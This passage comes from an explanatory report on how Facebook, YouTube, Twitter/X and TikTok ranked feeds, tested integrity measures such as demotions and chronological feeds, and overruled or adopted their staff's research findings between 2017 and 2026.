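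The company also cut the maximum weight of live video from 600 to 60, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of Merrill and Oremus's reporting. For a video at the old maximum, this equaled a 90% demotion, though a live video could still get 60 times the weight of an ordinary post. The cap did not require a classifier to decide whether a video was harmful. The summary does not identify who proposed the cap or give the loss of engagement Facebook expected.

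The committee's staff concluded that fear of Republican politicians had held Facebook back more than the pursuit of engagement had. Two exceptions are the experiments that Facebook's engineers described in November 2020 and the lifting of the invitation limit, for which the recorded reason was growth.

### "Bad for the world"

Facebook had asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. The team then trained a classifier to predict which posts users would consider bad for the world and tested demoting posts based on its predictions. The project appears in internal records as "P(Bad for the World)", where P stands for probability.

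The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but users also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote in a summary obtained by Roose and colleagues. Facebook approved a second version, which demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. It left more objectionable content in the feed and did not reduce sessions or time spent.

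A broader measure can remove fewer views, as an invented example shows. Suppose the first version cuts the views of the 10 worst posts by 80%, and the second cuts the views of those posts and 10 others by 30%. If each post would have had 100 views, the first version removes 800 views and the second removes 600. The 10 worst posts keep 20% of their views under the first version and 70% under the second.

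This is a clear case of "weakened", and it shows how a strict guardrail metric can limit a proposal. The published accounts give no figure for the fall in sessions or the length of the tests, so the team may have given up much of the benefit to avoid a small or temporary loss. Facebook's own long experiment with quality measures had shown that an early loss of activity can reverse over two years.

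Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne responded that the company never makes a News Feed change "solely" because of its effect on time spent. The team's summary gives the drop in sessions as the reason for trying something else. This doesn't contradict Osborne's statement, because the summary concerns sessions rather than time spent and doesn't rule out other reasons.

Cunningham thought the project's design was incoherent, because it tried to reduce bad content while appearing to follow users' preferences. Executives were also losing confidence in MSI, the measure the project had to work around. Before the election, Hegeman and Rosen both thought MSI worked badly for political content, and Hegeman hoped to replace it with a survey of users' satisfaction.

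### "Correct the record" and "hate bait"

Two other proposals met political objections, according to people who spoke to Roose and colleagues. "Correct the record" would have notified users who had interacted with a false story and sent them to a fact-check. Facebook already did this for people who had shared false claims about Covid-19. Policy executives vetoed extending it to other subjects because they feared most notices would go to people who had shared stories from right-wing websites.

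"Hate bait" was a classifier for posts that did not break the hate speech rules but drew large numbers of hateful comments. Facebook used it to demote posts in groups. It did not extend the demotion to pages, which publishers use, after the policy team determined that right-wing publishers would be most affected.

Rosen disputed both accounts. He said "correct the record" had been less effective than hoped, so the company had focused on other ways to reduce misinformation. He argued that applying "hate bait" to pages could punish publishers for what their followers wrote, and that opponents could sabotage a page by filling it with toxic comments. He denied that Facebook had shelved either project because of politics or a drop in usage.

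The sabotage argument is a good reason to treat pages and groups differently, since anyone can comment on most public pages, whereas a group can keep strangers out. Rosen's answer on "correct the record" is harder to judge without the test results, especially since Facebook kept the notices for Covid-19. The first proposal counts as "refused" and the second as "adopted in part". The published accounts of both decisions differ on the reason but not on what Facebook shipped.

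### The memo on political influence

Cunningham, the departing employee who wrote the December 2020 memo on Public Policy's vetoes, later co-wrote the 2024 paper on ranking for quality. The memo's clearest example is the July 2020 refusal of changes to how Facebook recommended groups. This case is stronger evidence than most because the memo quotes the written objection, so it does not depend on anyone's later memory of a meeting.

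Public Policy could also weaken a demotion after launch. Pages that repeatedly posted false stories were supposed to be classed as repeat offenders and lose reach. Early in 2020 the department filed several requests to lift that status, mostly for large conservative pages such as Breitbart and PragerU, and in some it cited the risk of a political backlash. Another former data scientist, Dmitry Borodaenko, told the committee's staff about a document with more than 30 cases in which Public Policy had removed penalties. Conservative pages may have had more penalties to contest, since outlets on the right posted a larger share of the stories that fact-checkers rated false, but that would not make fear of a backlash a proper reason to lift them.

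Cunningham's proposed firewall would let Public Policy keep dealing with governments and explaining Facebook's decisions, but not help make them. A separate team could advise on local law. Facebook's advertising rules already worked in a similar way, according to the company's internal file. Cunningham did not expect much from the new Oversight Board, an outside body that rules on individual posts, because it had no power over ranking.

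Several colleagues had made the same case. Kaushik Iyer, an engineering director in civic integrity, had recommended in June 2020 that the policy organisation be split, and Chakrabarti had suggested it too. Rosen later told Chakrabarti that such talk "did not befit a leader at the company". Executives knew about the proposal and chose not to adopt it. By September, a list of awkward topics prepared for Sheryl Sandberg included "continued requests to 'break up' the policy org".

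Twitter was still subject to political pressure, even though its lobbying and rule-writing teams had separate reporting lines. The committee's staff found that Twitter's leaders had rejected a rule against coded incitement after months of warnings from their safety team, partly because it would have affected more of President Trump's supporters. Separate reporting lines can keep lobbyists from writing the rules, but the executives who oversee both teams still worry about politicians.

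In the comments, one colleague argued that the memo contradicted itself because Cunningham objected to senior executives interfering with speech but also wanted Facebook to be more opinionated about what was good. The colleague also doubted that fact-checkers were free of political motives. Cunningham replied that an institution could have firm standards without being partisan, citing the Wall Street Journal and the Economist, but admitted that the argument might not be fully coherent. The objection exposes a gap in the proposal, because a firewall only determines who may take part in a decision, and those people still need a standard that users on both sides will accept.

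### The end of the civic team

On December 2, 2020, Rosen announced that Facebook would split Civic Integrity's work among separate teams. One would develop long-term responses to harm, another would build tools, and a third would monitor and contain emerging problems. Fortune reported that the dissolved team had 300 people. Facebook told the committee that it wanted to improve its integrity work and apply the civic team's lessons across the company.

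Friction between Civic Integrity and other teams was another motive for the plan. In an email to Hegeman about possible reorganisations, Rosen wrote that the "rocky relationship" between News Feed and Civic Integrity was among his main concerns. Rosen had also told Chakrabarti that meeting expectations would require "zero drama" in work with other departments, which Chakrabarti took as a warning against dissent. Executives had discussed the plan since the summer, so it cannot have been a response to the disputes over Stop the Steal.

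Some of the friction may have been the team's own fault, since other integrity teams did not much like it either. But a team whose job is to argue against popular launches will cause friction even if it behaves well. If a manager counts that friction against it, the team can keep its good rating only by arguing less. Chakrabarti also complained that Rosen had told the team to focus on carrying out policies rather than influencing them. A larger central group could still build classifiers under that instruction, but it would have less chance to challenge how Facebook used them.

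Chakrabarti left in the autumn of 2021. Haugen told Congress that dissolving the civic team felt like "a betrayal of the promises" made to people who had sacrificed a great deal to protect the election. According to Bloomberg, when the team was dissolved, Haugen became aware of what she called conflicts between Facebook's profits and the common good.

Haugen used the documents she had copied to support eight complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors. One accused Facebook of misleading investors about the effects of the 2018 ranking change. Osborne replied that the company was confident its disclosures gave investors the information they needed. The complaints shifted the dispute from product decisions, which Facebook was free to make, to whether its public statements were true.

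### Would a chronological feed have been better?

Haugen urged Congress to push platforms back towards feeds ordered mostly by time. Researchers had already tested such a feed with Meta, in the same project as the experiment that removed reshares. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, one group of participants saw the newest posts first.

According to Iyer's summary of the results, the share of Facebook content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds in the chronological feed, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Users saw slightly less from sources on both their own political side (48.1% of content compared with 53.7% in the ranked feed) and the other side. The researchers found no significant difference in polarization, knowledge of the news or political participation. They cautioned that three months might be too short to show an effect, and that participants still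 saw posts that friends with ranked feeds had chosen to share.

The rise in untrustworthy content is a problem for Haugen's proposal. A purely chronological feed removes the reward for provoking comments, along with every demotion that integrity staff have persuaded the company to adopt.

When the first papers came out in 2023, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that they added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarization. Columbia Journalism Review reported that some of the researchers strongly disagreed with this interpretation. Meta also asked the journal Science to add a question mark to "Wired to Split", the title of its package on the studies, but Science refused.

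The experiment had also overlapped with the emergency measures, as Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* pointed out at the time. Using Meta's data on views of links to more than a thousand news sources, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) found in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day. The control group had therefore been using a ranking that showed less untrustworthy news than usual, which made Facebook's normal algorithm look better than it was.

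The researchers had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The drop in untrustworthy content began on November 3, so it affected only 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the emergency measures lowered the ranked feed's figure by 24% on those days, the gap under normal ranking would have been roughly 32%. If they had lowered it by that much throughout the experiment, the gap would have been about 22%. On either assumption, Facebook's normal ranking still showed less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, though by a smaller margin than the published one.

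The 24% figure is uncertain. Bagchi and colleagues judged news sources by outside ratings, while the original researchers used Facebook's records of users with repeated misinformation reports. The drop lasted until March 8, although Facebook switched off the news-quality boost between December 10 and January 13. Other measures or changes in the news may explain part of the drop. Bagchi and colleagues could not separate these causes because Facebook has never published the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes.

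Thorp and Vinson (2024) discussed the criticism in *Context matters in social media*, an editorial in Science. According to the Wall Street Journal's account of the editorial, quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the emergency measures might have affected the paper's conclusions. The original researchers had acknowledged in the paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but they had not reported the 63 changes. In its 2021 memo on polarization, however, Facebook stressed that it had spoken publicly about the measures, which it described as a response to "specific and unusual signals" around the election.

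Przemyslaw Grabowicz, one of the critics and the senior author of the research, applauded Facebook for introducing the measures, according to University College Dublin's account. He and his co-authors suggested that such a ranking might be worth keeping outside election periods, as Facebook's employees had asked in November 2020.

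## Internal research and ranking at YouTube, Twitter and TikTok, 2017–2026

Nobody has leaked files from YouTube, Twitter or TikTok on the scale of Haugen's disclosures about Facebook. Most of what outsiders know about YouTube's internal disputes comes from interviews with its staff. Twitter's researchers published some of their own findings, and US states obtained TikTok's internal documents for a lawsuit. These sources are enough to check whether Facebook was unusual, but not to count how often staff at the other companies lost an argument.

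### YouTube's billion hours

In 2012 YouTube concluded that the more people watched, the more advertisements it could show them. It set a company-wide goal of one billion hours of viewing a day and rebuilt its recommendation system to reach it, which it did in October 2016. Mark Bergen described the consequences in an April 2019 Bloomberg report, which the Daily Herald reprinted as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*. Bergen spoke with more than 20 people who worked at YouTube or had recently left.

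The engineers who built the system did not choose its goal. Paul Covington, a co-author of the main paper on it, told a conference in March 2017 that the choice was "kind of a product decision", made by a separate division. As at Facebook, staff who worried about what the system promoted therefore had to persuade someone else.

Before leaving Google, YouTube's owner, in 2016, the privacy engineer Yonatan Zunger proposed a third tier between removing a video and treating it like any other. Videos close to breaking the rules would stay on the site, but YouTube would stop recommending them. He reasoned that bad actors quickly learn where the limits are and stay just inside them. The head of YouTube policy rejected the idea. Bergen's report doesn't give a reason for the refusal or an estimate of the watch time at stake.

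Policy staff lost a similar argument in 2018. That February, a video falsely claiming that victims of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, were "crisis actors" went viral on YouTube's trending page. The staff suggested limiting recommendations on the page to vetted news sources, but management refused. Bergen's source did not know why, but noted that YouTube was trying to increase news viewing at the time.

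In early 2018 a YouTube employee grouped videos by the far-right "alt-right" movement into a separate category. *Top Takeaways From Bloomberg's Investigation of YouTube* (Bergen, 2019) reports that the category ranked among YouTube's most popular by engagement, along with music, sports and gaming. A person familiar with the executive team did not recall seeing the experiment. The result shows that the audience was large, but not that an extreme video holds viewers better than an ordinary one. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, denied that extreme content gets more engagement.

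YouTube also denied putting engagement above everything else. A spokeswoman told Bloomberg that since 2017 the company had recommended videos using a measure called "responsibility", which included millions of survey responses a week. YouTube would not describe the measure fully, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight it had relative to watch time.

A former executive said lawyers had told YouTube employees outside the moderation teams not to look for questionable videos, because knowing about them could weaken the company's legal position. If that is true, it is another reason YouTube's records might contain few warnings, and a lack of internal findings would be poor evidence that staff saw no problem.

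Senior executives sometimes stopped a plan because of the harm it might do. In October 2017 Susan Wojcicki, YouTube's chief executive, proposed paying video makers according to engagement instead of the advertisements on their own videos. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, refused. Two people familiar with the exchange said Pichai feared the plan would worsen "filter bubbles" by showing people even more of what they already believed. Another person said the company dropped the plan because it would make payments too complicated.

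### YouTube's borderline-content change

On January 25, 2019, YouTube announced that it would begin recommending less "borderline content" and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting a phony miracle cure. The videos would remain available and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers. The change began in the United States with a very small set of videos. Outside evaluators rate videos using public guidelines, and YouTube trains models on their ratings to find similar videos.

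This was close to the third tier that Zunger had proposed at least two years earlier, so the outcome is "delayed" on the leverage scale. YouTube presented the change as an improvement for viewers, but it had faced two years of criticism from legislators and the press, and its policy staff had presumably known about Zunger's argument throughout. Outside pressure therefore explains the timing better than any new internal finding.

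The company published two figures for the effect. Google (2019) reported in June that views of this content from recommendations had dropped by over 50% in the United States. In December, after more than 30 changes, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported an average drop of 70% in watch time of this content, counting only recommendations from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. Later writers often overlook these differences and treat the figures as two readings of one measure.

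The same post gives a rough idea of how much viewing YouTube could have lost through the change. After the cuts, borderline content made up "a fraction of 1%" of what Americans watched. Even if all of that viewing had come from the recommendations that fell by 70%, its share before the cuts would have been less than 1% ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3%. The true share was probably much lower, since people also find such videos through searches and subscriptions. The loss would have been smaller still because many viewers will have watched something else instead. YouTube was giving up far less than Facebook would have risked by changing how it ranked every reshared post.

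Outsiders could check part of the claim. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, collected more than 8 million recommendations between October 2018 and February 2020. Each day they took the latest video from each of about 1,100 news and information channels and recorded the videos YouTube suggested next. A classifier then estimated whether each suggested video promoted a conspiracy theory. About 78% of the videos it flagged did promote one, and it flagged 86% of all the videos that did.

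| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2019 | US views of borderline content from recommendations | Down over 50% |
| YouTube, December 2019 | US watch time of borderline content from recommendations of channels the viewer did not subscribe to | Down 70% |
| Faddoul and colleagues | Conspiracy videos as a share of recommendations | Almost 10% in late 2018, briefly 3% around June 2019 |
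| Faddoul and colleagues | The same share, counting recommendations on popular videos more heavily | About 40% lower by early 2020 than at the announcement |

The audit supports YouTube's claim that it made a large cut, but it also found a rebound after mid-2019 that does not appear in YouTube's figures. Faddoul and colleagues could not determine the cause, but they suggest that video makers may have learned to avoid the filter or that YouTube may have relaxed its criteria because engagement fell.

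YouTube seems to have chosen what to demote largely channel by channel. Ten channels' combined share of recommended conspiracy videos fell from more than 20% to less than 0.5%, while the share from five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. The researchers found few recommendations of the kinds of video that YouTube had named in its announcement, and none of conspiracy videos about the coronavirus. They concluded that deciding what to demote was more a matter of policy than of technology.

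However, the researchers collected recommendations without logging in, so they could not see what YouTube recommended to people who already watched conspiracy videos. Their "conspiracy" category also differs from YouTube's "borderline content", and YouTube does not identify which videos it puts in that category.

*YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2020) compared how often people shared YouTube videos on Twitter and Reddit before and after YouTube announced the change. Sharing of videos labelled as conspiracies declined on both sites. But Reddit users shared more videos from channels that specialised in conspiracies, which suggests that some of the audience moved to milder videos from the same channels. The study had no control group of users who kept the old recommendations, so other events in early 2019 may explain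 part of both results.

### Twitter's study of image cropping

Twitter let a team publish studies of faults in Twitter's own products, which Facebook and YouTube did not often do. The Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team formed in 2021 under Rumman Chowdhury. Its best-known success was the withdrawal of an image-cropping tool. The tool did not rank posts, but the case shows what made it easy for a finding to change a product.

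From 2018 Twitter cropped photos in the feed using a model trained on records of where people look in a picture. The model scored each region by how likely it was to draw the eye, and the software centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. In September 2020 users posted examples in which the crop showed a white face and cut out a Black one.

Twitter promised to change its image cropping before it had finished studying it for bias. In the 2020 post *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, the company wrote that its analyses so far had not shown racial or gender bias, but that it would rely less on automatic cropping and give people more control.

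The researchers then joined randomly chosen photos of two people into one image and recorded which person the model favoured. An unbiased model would favour each group half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported departures from an even split of 8% in favour of women over men and 4% in favour of white people over Black people. The gap was 7% between white and Black women and 2% between white and Black men. The researchers did not confirm a further complaint that the tool focused on women's bodies. About three crops in 100 missed the head, for both men and women, and those centred on things like the number on a sports shirt.

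In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) explained how the automatic crop could amplify a small bias. If one face scores 0.80 and the other 0.79, a crop that can show only one face will show the first every time. They called this "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for picking the option with the highest value. They recommended removing the crop instead of adjusting the model, because even with a perfectly balanced model, people would not choose how their own photos appeared.

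In March 2021 Twitter began testing a version that showed photos of standard proportions in full. Users liked it, and Twitter had launched it for everyone by the time it announced its findings on May 19. The outcome counts as "adopted". Gizmodo (2022) credited the research with the withdrawal of automatic cropping, but the dates suggest that public complaints deserve at least as much credit, since Twitter had promised to reduce automatic cropping while its own tests still showed no bias.

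### Twitter's study of political amplification

The company's next major study did concern ranking. When Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on a chronological one. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They looked at tweets from 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Their measure was

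amplification = (share of ranked group reached ÷ share of chronological group reached − 1) × 100%

If 3% of users with the ranked feed see a party's tweets, and 2% of those with the chronological feed do, the amplification is 50%.

Ranking increased the reach of every major party. In six of the seven countries it helped the main right-wing party significantly more than the main left-wing one, and in Germany there was no significant difference. The gap was largest in Canada, where ranking increased the Conservatives' reach by 167% and the Liberals' by 43%. In the United Kingdom the increases were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

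The researchers found no link between party and amplification when they looked at politicians individually. This can happen because a party's members may reach the same people. For example, two politicians in each party might each reach 100 users in the chronological feed and 200 in the ranked feed.

| | Users reached by the party, chronological | Users reached by the party, ranked | Party's amplification |
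|---|---|---|---|
| Party A, no shared audience in the ranked feed | 200 | 400 | 100% |
| Party B, much of the ranked audience shared | 200 | 250 | 25% |

Every politician in the table has an amplification of 100%, yet Party A gains four times as much as Party B. Comparing the parties gives a better idea of how many voters each side reaches. The comparison between individual politicians is evidence against the idea that Twitter's software favoured conservatives as such.

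Huszár and colleagues also warned that the two groups were not fully separate. People with the chronological feed saw what people with the ranked feed shared, which probably made the measured differences too small. Twitter had used results from the same experiment to improve its ranking, so the feed being tested kept changing.

The study did not explain the gap. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021) offered one possible explanation. Conservative politicians were more often "ratioed", meaning their tweets drew many more replies than likes or retweets, usually because people were criticising them. A ranking that counts replies as interest would then spread the tweets of politicians whom many users dislike, a weakness Facebook's points for comments shared.

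There is no sign that the study changed the ranking. When it came out in October 2021, Twitter wrote that it needed a "root cause analysis" to decide "what, if any, changes" to make. Twitter would regard the gap as a problem if it came from how the algorithm was built rather than from how people interacted with it. Those causes are hard to separate in a system that learns from people's interactions. This standard also left the team without an agreed target, since giving every party equal amplification would have been a political decision. The grade "refused" doesn't quite fit, because the researchers had not proposed a particular change.

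Twitter's researchers also examined one of the company's own demotions, a model that excluded mildly abusive English tweets from amplification. Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues found that it wrongly penalised people who were using reclaimed slurs, answering abuse or simply mentioning their identity (*A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, 2022). Integrity measures can therefore cause harm, which a team will miss if it counts only the abuse they reduce.

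### The end of the team, and X's ranking since

Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, and within about a week the company dismissed all but one member of its ethics team, according to a former member quoted by Gizmodo. It also cut its human rights team. The ethics team's permission to publish did not protect it under a new owner. Fortune (2023) reported that, according to former employees, the team had been working on "important new research on political bias". Twitter did not respond to Gizmodo's questions, and the dismissals were part of cuts to around half the staff, so they do not show that Musk objected to that research.

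The company, which Musk renamed X in 2023, has since released parts of its code. A file in the March 2023 release appeared to value a reply at 27 retweets or 54 likes, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. If mockery did explain the amplification of conservative politicians, this ranking would have kept rewarding mockery. The release left out many of the model's weights and all of the data, so nobody could use it to reproduce a feed.

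Outside researchers have continued the work on political amplification. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compares ranked and chronological Twitter feeds that real users saw in February 2023. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from ranking than left-leaning or neutral ones. Influence was much more concentrated in the ranked feed, largely because of Musk's account. Accounts that he replied to or retweeted also gained more visibility than others.

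What people see also depends on their politics. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used artificial accounts on X during that year's US presidential election. Left-leaning accounts saw the top liberal voices over 50% more than politically balanced accounts did, and right-leaning accounts saw a similar increase in the top conservative ones. Musk was among the figures whose visibility the ranking reduced most for left-leaning accounts.

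In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested whether the ranking affects opinions. In summer 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Users who were moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one shifted 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events, and they used X more. Users who were moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no such change.

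The researchers think the difference arises because the ranked feed leads people to follow conservative activists, and they keep following them after turning ranking off. The effect is small and limited to a minority of users, since only 24% had been using the chronological feed. But it weakens the inference, common since the 2020 Meta experiments, that ranking has no political influence if turning it off changes nothing.

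In January 2026 X published a new system built on Grok, Musk's AI model. X had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", according to the code's documentation, quoted by PPC Land. The model learns from each user's history which posts they are likely to respond to. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* argues that any bias now lies in what the model has learned rather than in rules that outsiders can read. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on the published code, explains that X still combines the model's predictions using weights. Outsiders can read those weights, but the code doesn't show why the model predicts that a particular user will reply to a particular post.

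### TikTok's documents in the state lawsuits

In October 2024 more than a dozen US attorneys general sued TikTok over its effects on young users. Kentucky had blacked out passages in its complaint, but reporters at Kentucky Public Radio could still copy and paste the hidden text. After the station published excerpts, a judge sealed the complaint, and NPR then reported on the hidden passages in more detail. Kentucky selected this material from TikTok's internal documents to help win its case.

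According to the complaint, TikTok's research found that "compulsive usage correlates with a slew of negative mental health effects", including anxiety and loss of memory and empathy. This correlation does not show how much of the harm TikTok caused. The complaint also says the company determined that users formed a habit after watching 260 videos, which the state calculated could take less than 35 minutes. The state claims that a user is then likely to be addicted, but the company's finding was about habits, not addiction.

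TikTok's public response to such concerns included a prompt that appears after teenagers have used the app for 60 minutes in a day, which they can dismiss by entering a passcode. In the company's tests, the prompt reduced average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. One measure of its success was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and a project manager wrote that the goal was not to reduce time spent. According to the state, TikTok did not try to make the prompt more effective after seeing the result.

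A different internal review found that TikTok's main feed contained many videos of "not attractive subjects", and the complaint alleges that the company then changed its ranking algorithm to show fewer of them. The state argued that this promoted a narrow idea of beauty that could hurt young users. If the allegation is accurate, staff findings could affect ranking at TikTok when the aim was a more appealing feed.

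Alex Haurek, a TikTok spokesman, said that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context", and pointed to safety features the company had introduced voluntarily. His statement did not include a different figure for the time limit.

In January 2026 TikTok settled with a young woman who had sued it and other companies, shortly before the Los Angeles trial that ended in a March verdict against Meta and YouTube. The settlement did not resolve the states' cases. Also in January, a new joint venture with mostly American owners took over TikTok's US operations and committed to retraining the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. The documents in the Kentucky complaint describe the system before that change.

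### Why some findings changed the product

Publishing a finding did not by itself give Twitter's researchers much leverage. They published both the cropping study and the amplification study, but the company changed only cropping, as it had already promised to do. Publication did let outsiders test the results and propose explanations. Researchers studying YouTube had to build their own record of its recommendations before they could question the company's figures.

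The kind of remedy mattered more. Twitter could replace the crop with the whole photo, which users preferred, and it reported no loss of activity. YouTube's change affected ranking, but only for a small part of what people watched. A remedy for political amplification would have affected the whole feed and required Twitter to decide how much reach each side should get. Facebook's executives also more readily accepted changes to limited categories of posts than changes to the general formula.

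Executive support is harder to trace in these cases. Pichai's refusal of the payment plan suggests that one senior executive could do what YouTube's policy staff could not. But such support can disappear quickly. Facebook's integrity staff lost their main sponsor when Chris Cox left, and Twitter's ethics team was cut within about a week of the company changing owners.

Outside pressure came before YouTube's change, the end of Twitter's crop and TikTok's time limit, so it is the most consistent influence of the four. It made the companies respond but did not determine whether their responses worked. YouTube set out to reduce recommendations of certain videos, and an independent audit confirmed a substantial fall. TikTok judged its time limit partly by press coverage, so it had little reason to build something stronger when time spent on the app fell by only a minute and a half.

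## Meta after the leak, 2021–2025

Haugen's disclosures in autumn 2021 brought Facebook's integrity researchers more public attention than ever before. Within months the company chose a stronger version of a ranking change that some of them had wanted for years, but limited it to politics and other sensitive subjects. The company also made it harder for the researchers to share their findings with colleagues.

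### Who could read the research

Employees had long been able to read most discussions on Workplace, the company's internal version of Facebook. In October 2021 the company told them it would restrict access to groups on subjects such as platform safety and election integrity, according to Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups*. The company said leaks made teams less effective, lowered their morale and could put staff at risk.

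*Meta goes into lockdown* (Heath, 2021) describes how the restriction worked. The company made a list of its integrity staff, who numbered just over 6,000, and some people in related departments. Those on the list could join the closed groups automatically, and everyone else had to apply. Employees pointed out that this wouldn't have stopped Haugen, who worked in integrity. A senior engineer warned that the rest of the company already understood little about integrity work and would now understand less. This was a loss for integrity staff because their main power was to advise.

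Researchers also needed more permission. Senior leaders, including Nick Clegg, asked for another review of integrity reports before staff shared them, even in private groups, and some projects needed approval from more managers before work began. The legal and communications department pulled two approved talks from an internal research summit, one of them about efforts against hate speech and bullying. Some researchers also had to separate findings their data supported from opinion, which seems sensible because the leaked files often mix the two. Andrew Bosworth, the incoming chief technology officer, argued that open access had become less useful anyway, because people in such a large company rarely came across anything relevant by chance.

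Meta also moved researchers from its separate apps into one central unit, in a change affecting about 50 people, according to ETCentric's *Meta Reorganizes Research Team and Deploys ‘Few-Shot’ AI*. The head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, said this would help them collaborate and apply findings across every app. The move may also have made them depend less on product managers but hear about planned launches later.

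In September 2025, two former researchers told a Senate subcommittee that Meta had used legal strategies to hide damaging research after the leak, as Hughes (2025) reported in *Lockdown on research was ‘pure Meta,’ whistleblower tells US senators*. Meta denied that lawyers could approve or reject projects and said they never edited results. In written answers to the senators, Sattizahn (2025) replied that this did not match the experience of researchers at Meta, and Savage (2025) made the narrower complaint that, although Meta had no blanket ban on studying children, legal reviews made such studies much slower in a company that expected quick results. Delays like this can end a project even if nobody rejects it.

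### Less politics in the feed

In January 2021, weeks after the attack on the Capitol, Zuckerberg told investors that people didn't want "politics and fighting" to take over their experience, according to a newspaper article in a hearing record of the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2023). Facebook began testing a reduction in political posts in February. *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021) announced that the reduction would be temporary and would affect a small share of users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, and then in the United States.

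Their post became a public log of the changes, including the August 2021 decision to put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts, which was extended worldwide in July 2022. But the log omits a more drastic decision, which the Wall Street Journal uncovered in January 2023. According to the passages reproduced by Election Law Blog, Zuckerberg and Meta's board had grown tired of accusations of bias and censorship by late 2021. They chose the most extreme of the options they considered, which was to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible.

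Even the milder change was bigger than it appears in the log. An internal document quoted by Techdirt shows that Facebook had removed all the weight on predicted comments and shares for civic topics. For example, if a political article has a 10% chance of a like, a 12% chance of a comment and an 8% chance of a reshare, with weights of 1, 10 and 5, its score falls from 1.70 to 0.10. Other signals would then have to raise its score for it to appear near the top of anyone's feed. People used Facebook less after the change, but the company apparently considered the drop acceptable.

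Facebook's research soon found problems with the stronger demotion. Views of content from publishers that the company considered high quality fell more than views of content from less trusted ones. Complaints about misinformation rose, donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell, and users disliked the change. The share of American users who thought Facebook was bad for politics stayed at about 60%. An internal presentation warned that most users wanted at least as much civic content as they were getting, but disliked divisiveness and misinformation.

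Another analysis concluded that heavy demotion would make Facebook seem less political only at a "high and inefficient cost", and Zuckerberg ended the demotion by the end of June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs*. Facebook kept the change to comments and shares. A spokeswoman said the company had tested various approaches and settled on ones that reduced politics while giving people the experiences they wanted. By then political posts made up about 3% of what people saw, down from 6% in 2020. In 2023 Meta gave more weight to predictions based on user surveys and said it would avoid recommending political content, according to The Washington Times (2023).

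### How much attention news lost

Outside researchers estimated the effect on news from public data. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) covers 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations from January 2016 to February 2025, and the 7.9 billion reactions to them. The researchers lacked Meta's internal view counts, so they used reactions as a substitute. They used a statistical program to find dates when the pattern of reactions shifted, compared those dates with Meta's announcements, and then estimated the reactions to a typical post in each period.

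| Period | Reactions per news post |
|---|---|
| March 2018–April 2020 | 1,551 |
| April 2020–March 2021 | 2,397 |
| July 2021–April 2022 | 1,793 |
| April–October 2022 | 1,185 |
| October 2022–June 2023 | 845 |
| June 2023–April 2024 | 520 |
| April–December 2024 | 633 |
| December 2024–February 2025 | 1,193 |

Reactions fell by 78% from the peak to the lowest period. The peak included the pandemic, a presidential election and Facebook's emergency boost for high-quality news, so starting from it makes the fall look larger. Compared with the two years before the peak, reactions still fell by about two-thirds.

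To check that people hadn't simply become less active, Talaga and colleagues also followed 21 pages that had nothing to do with news, such as those of Netflix, Walmart and the National Football League. They compared the two groups with a ratio:

effect = (news after ÷ news before) ÷ (other pages after ÷ other pages before)

Reactions to news fell by 78% while reactions to the other pages rose by 78%, so news lost about 88% of its reactions relative to the other pages (0.22 ÷ 1.78 ≈ 0.12). This method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend if Facebook had not changed the ranking. Sports and entertainment pages may have gained for other reasons, so 88% probably overstates the effect of the ranking changes. However, news organisations did not post less over the period, and visits to a sample of their websites stayed fairly stable, so a general loss of interest in news does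 not explain the fall well.

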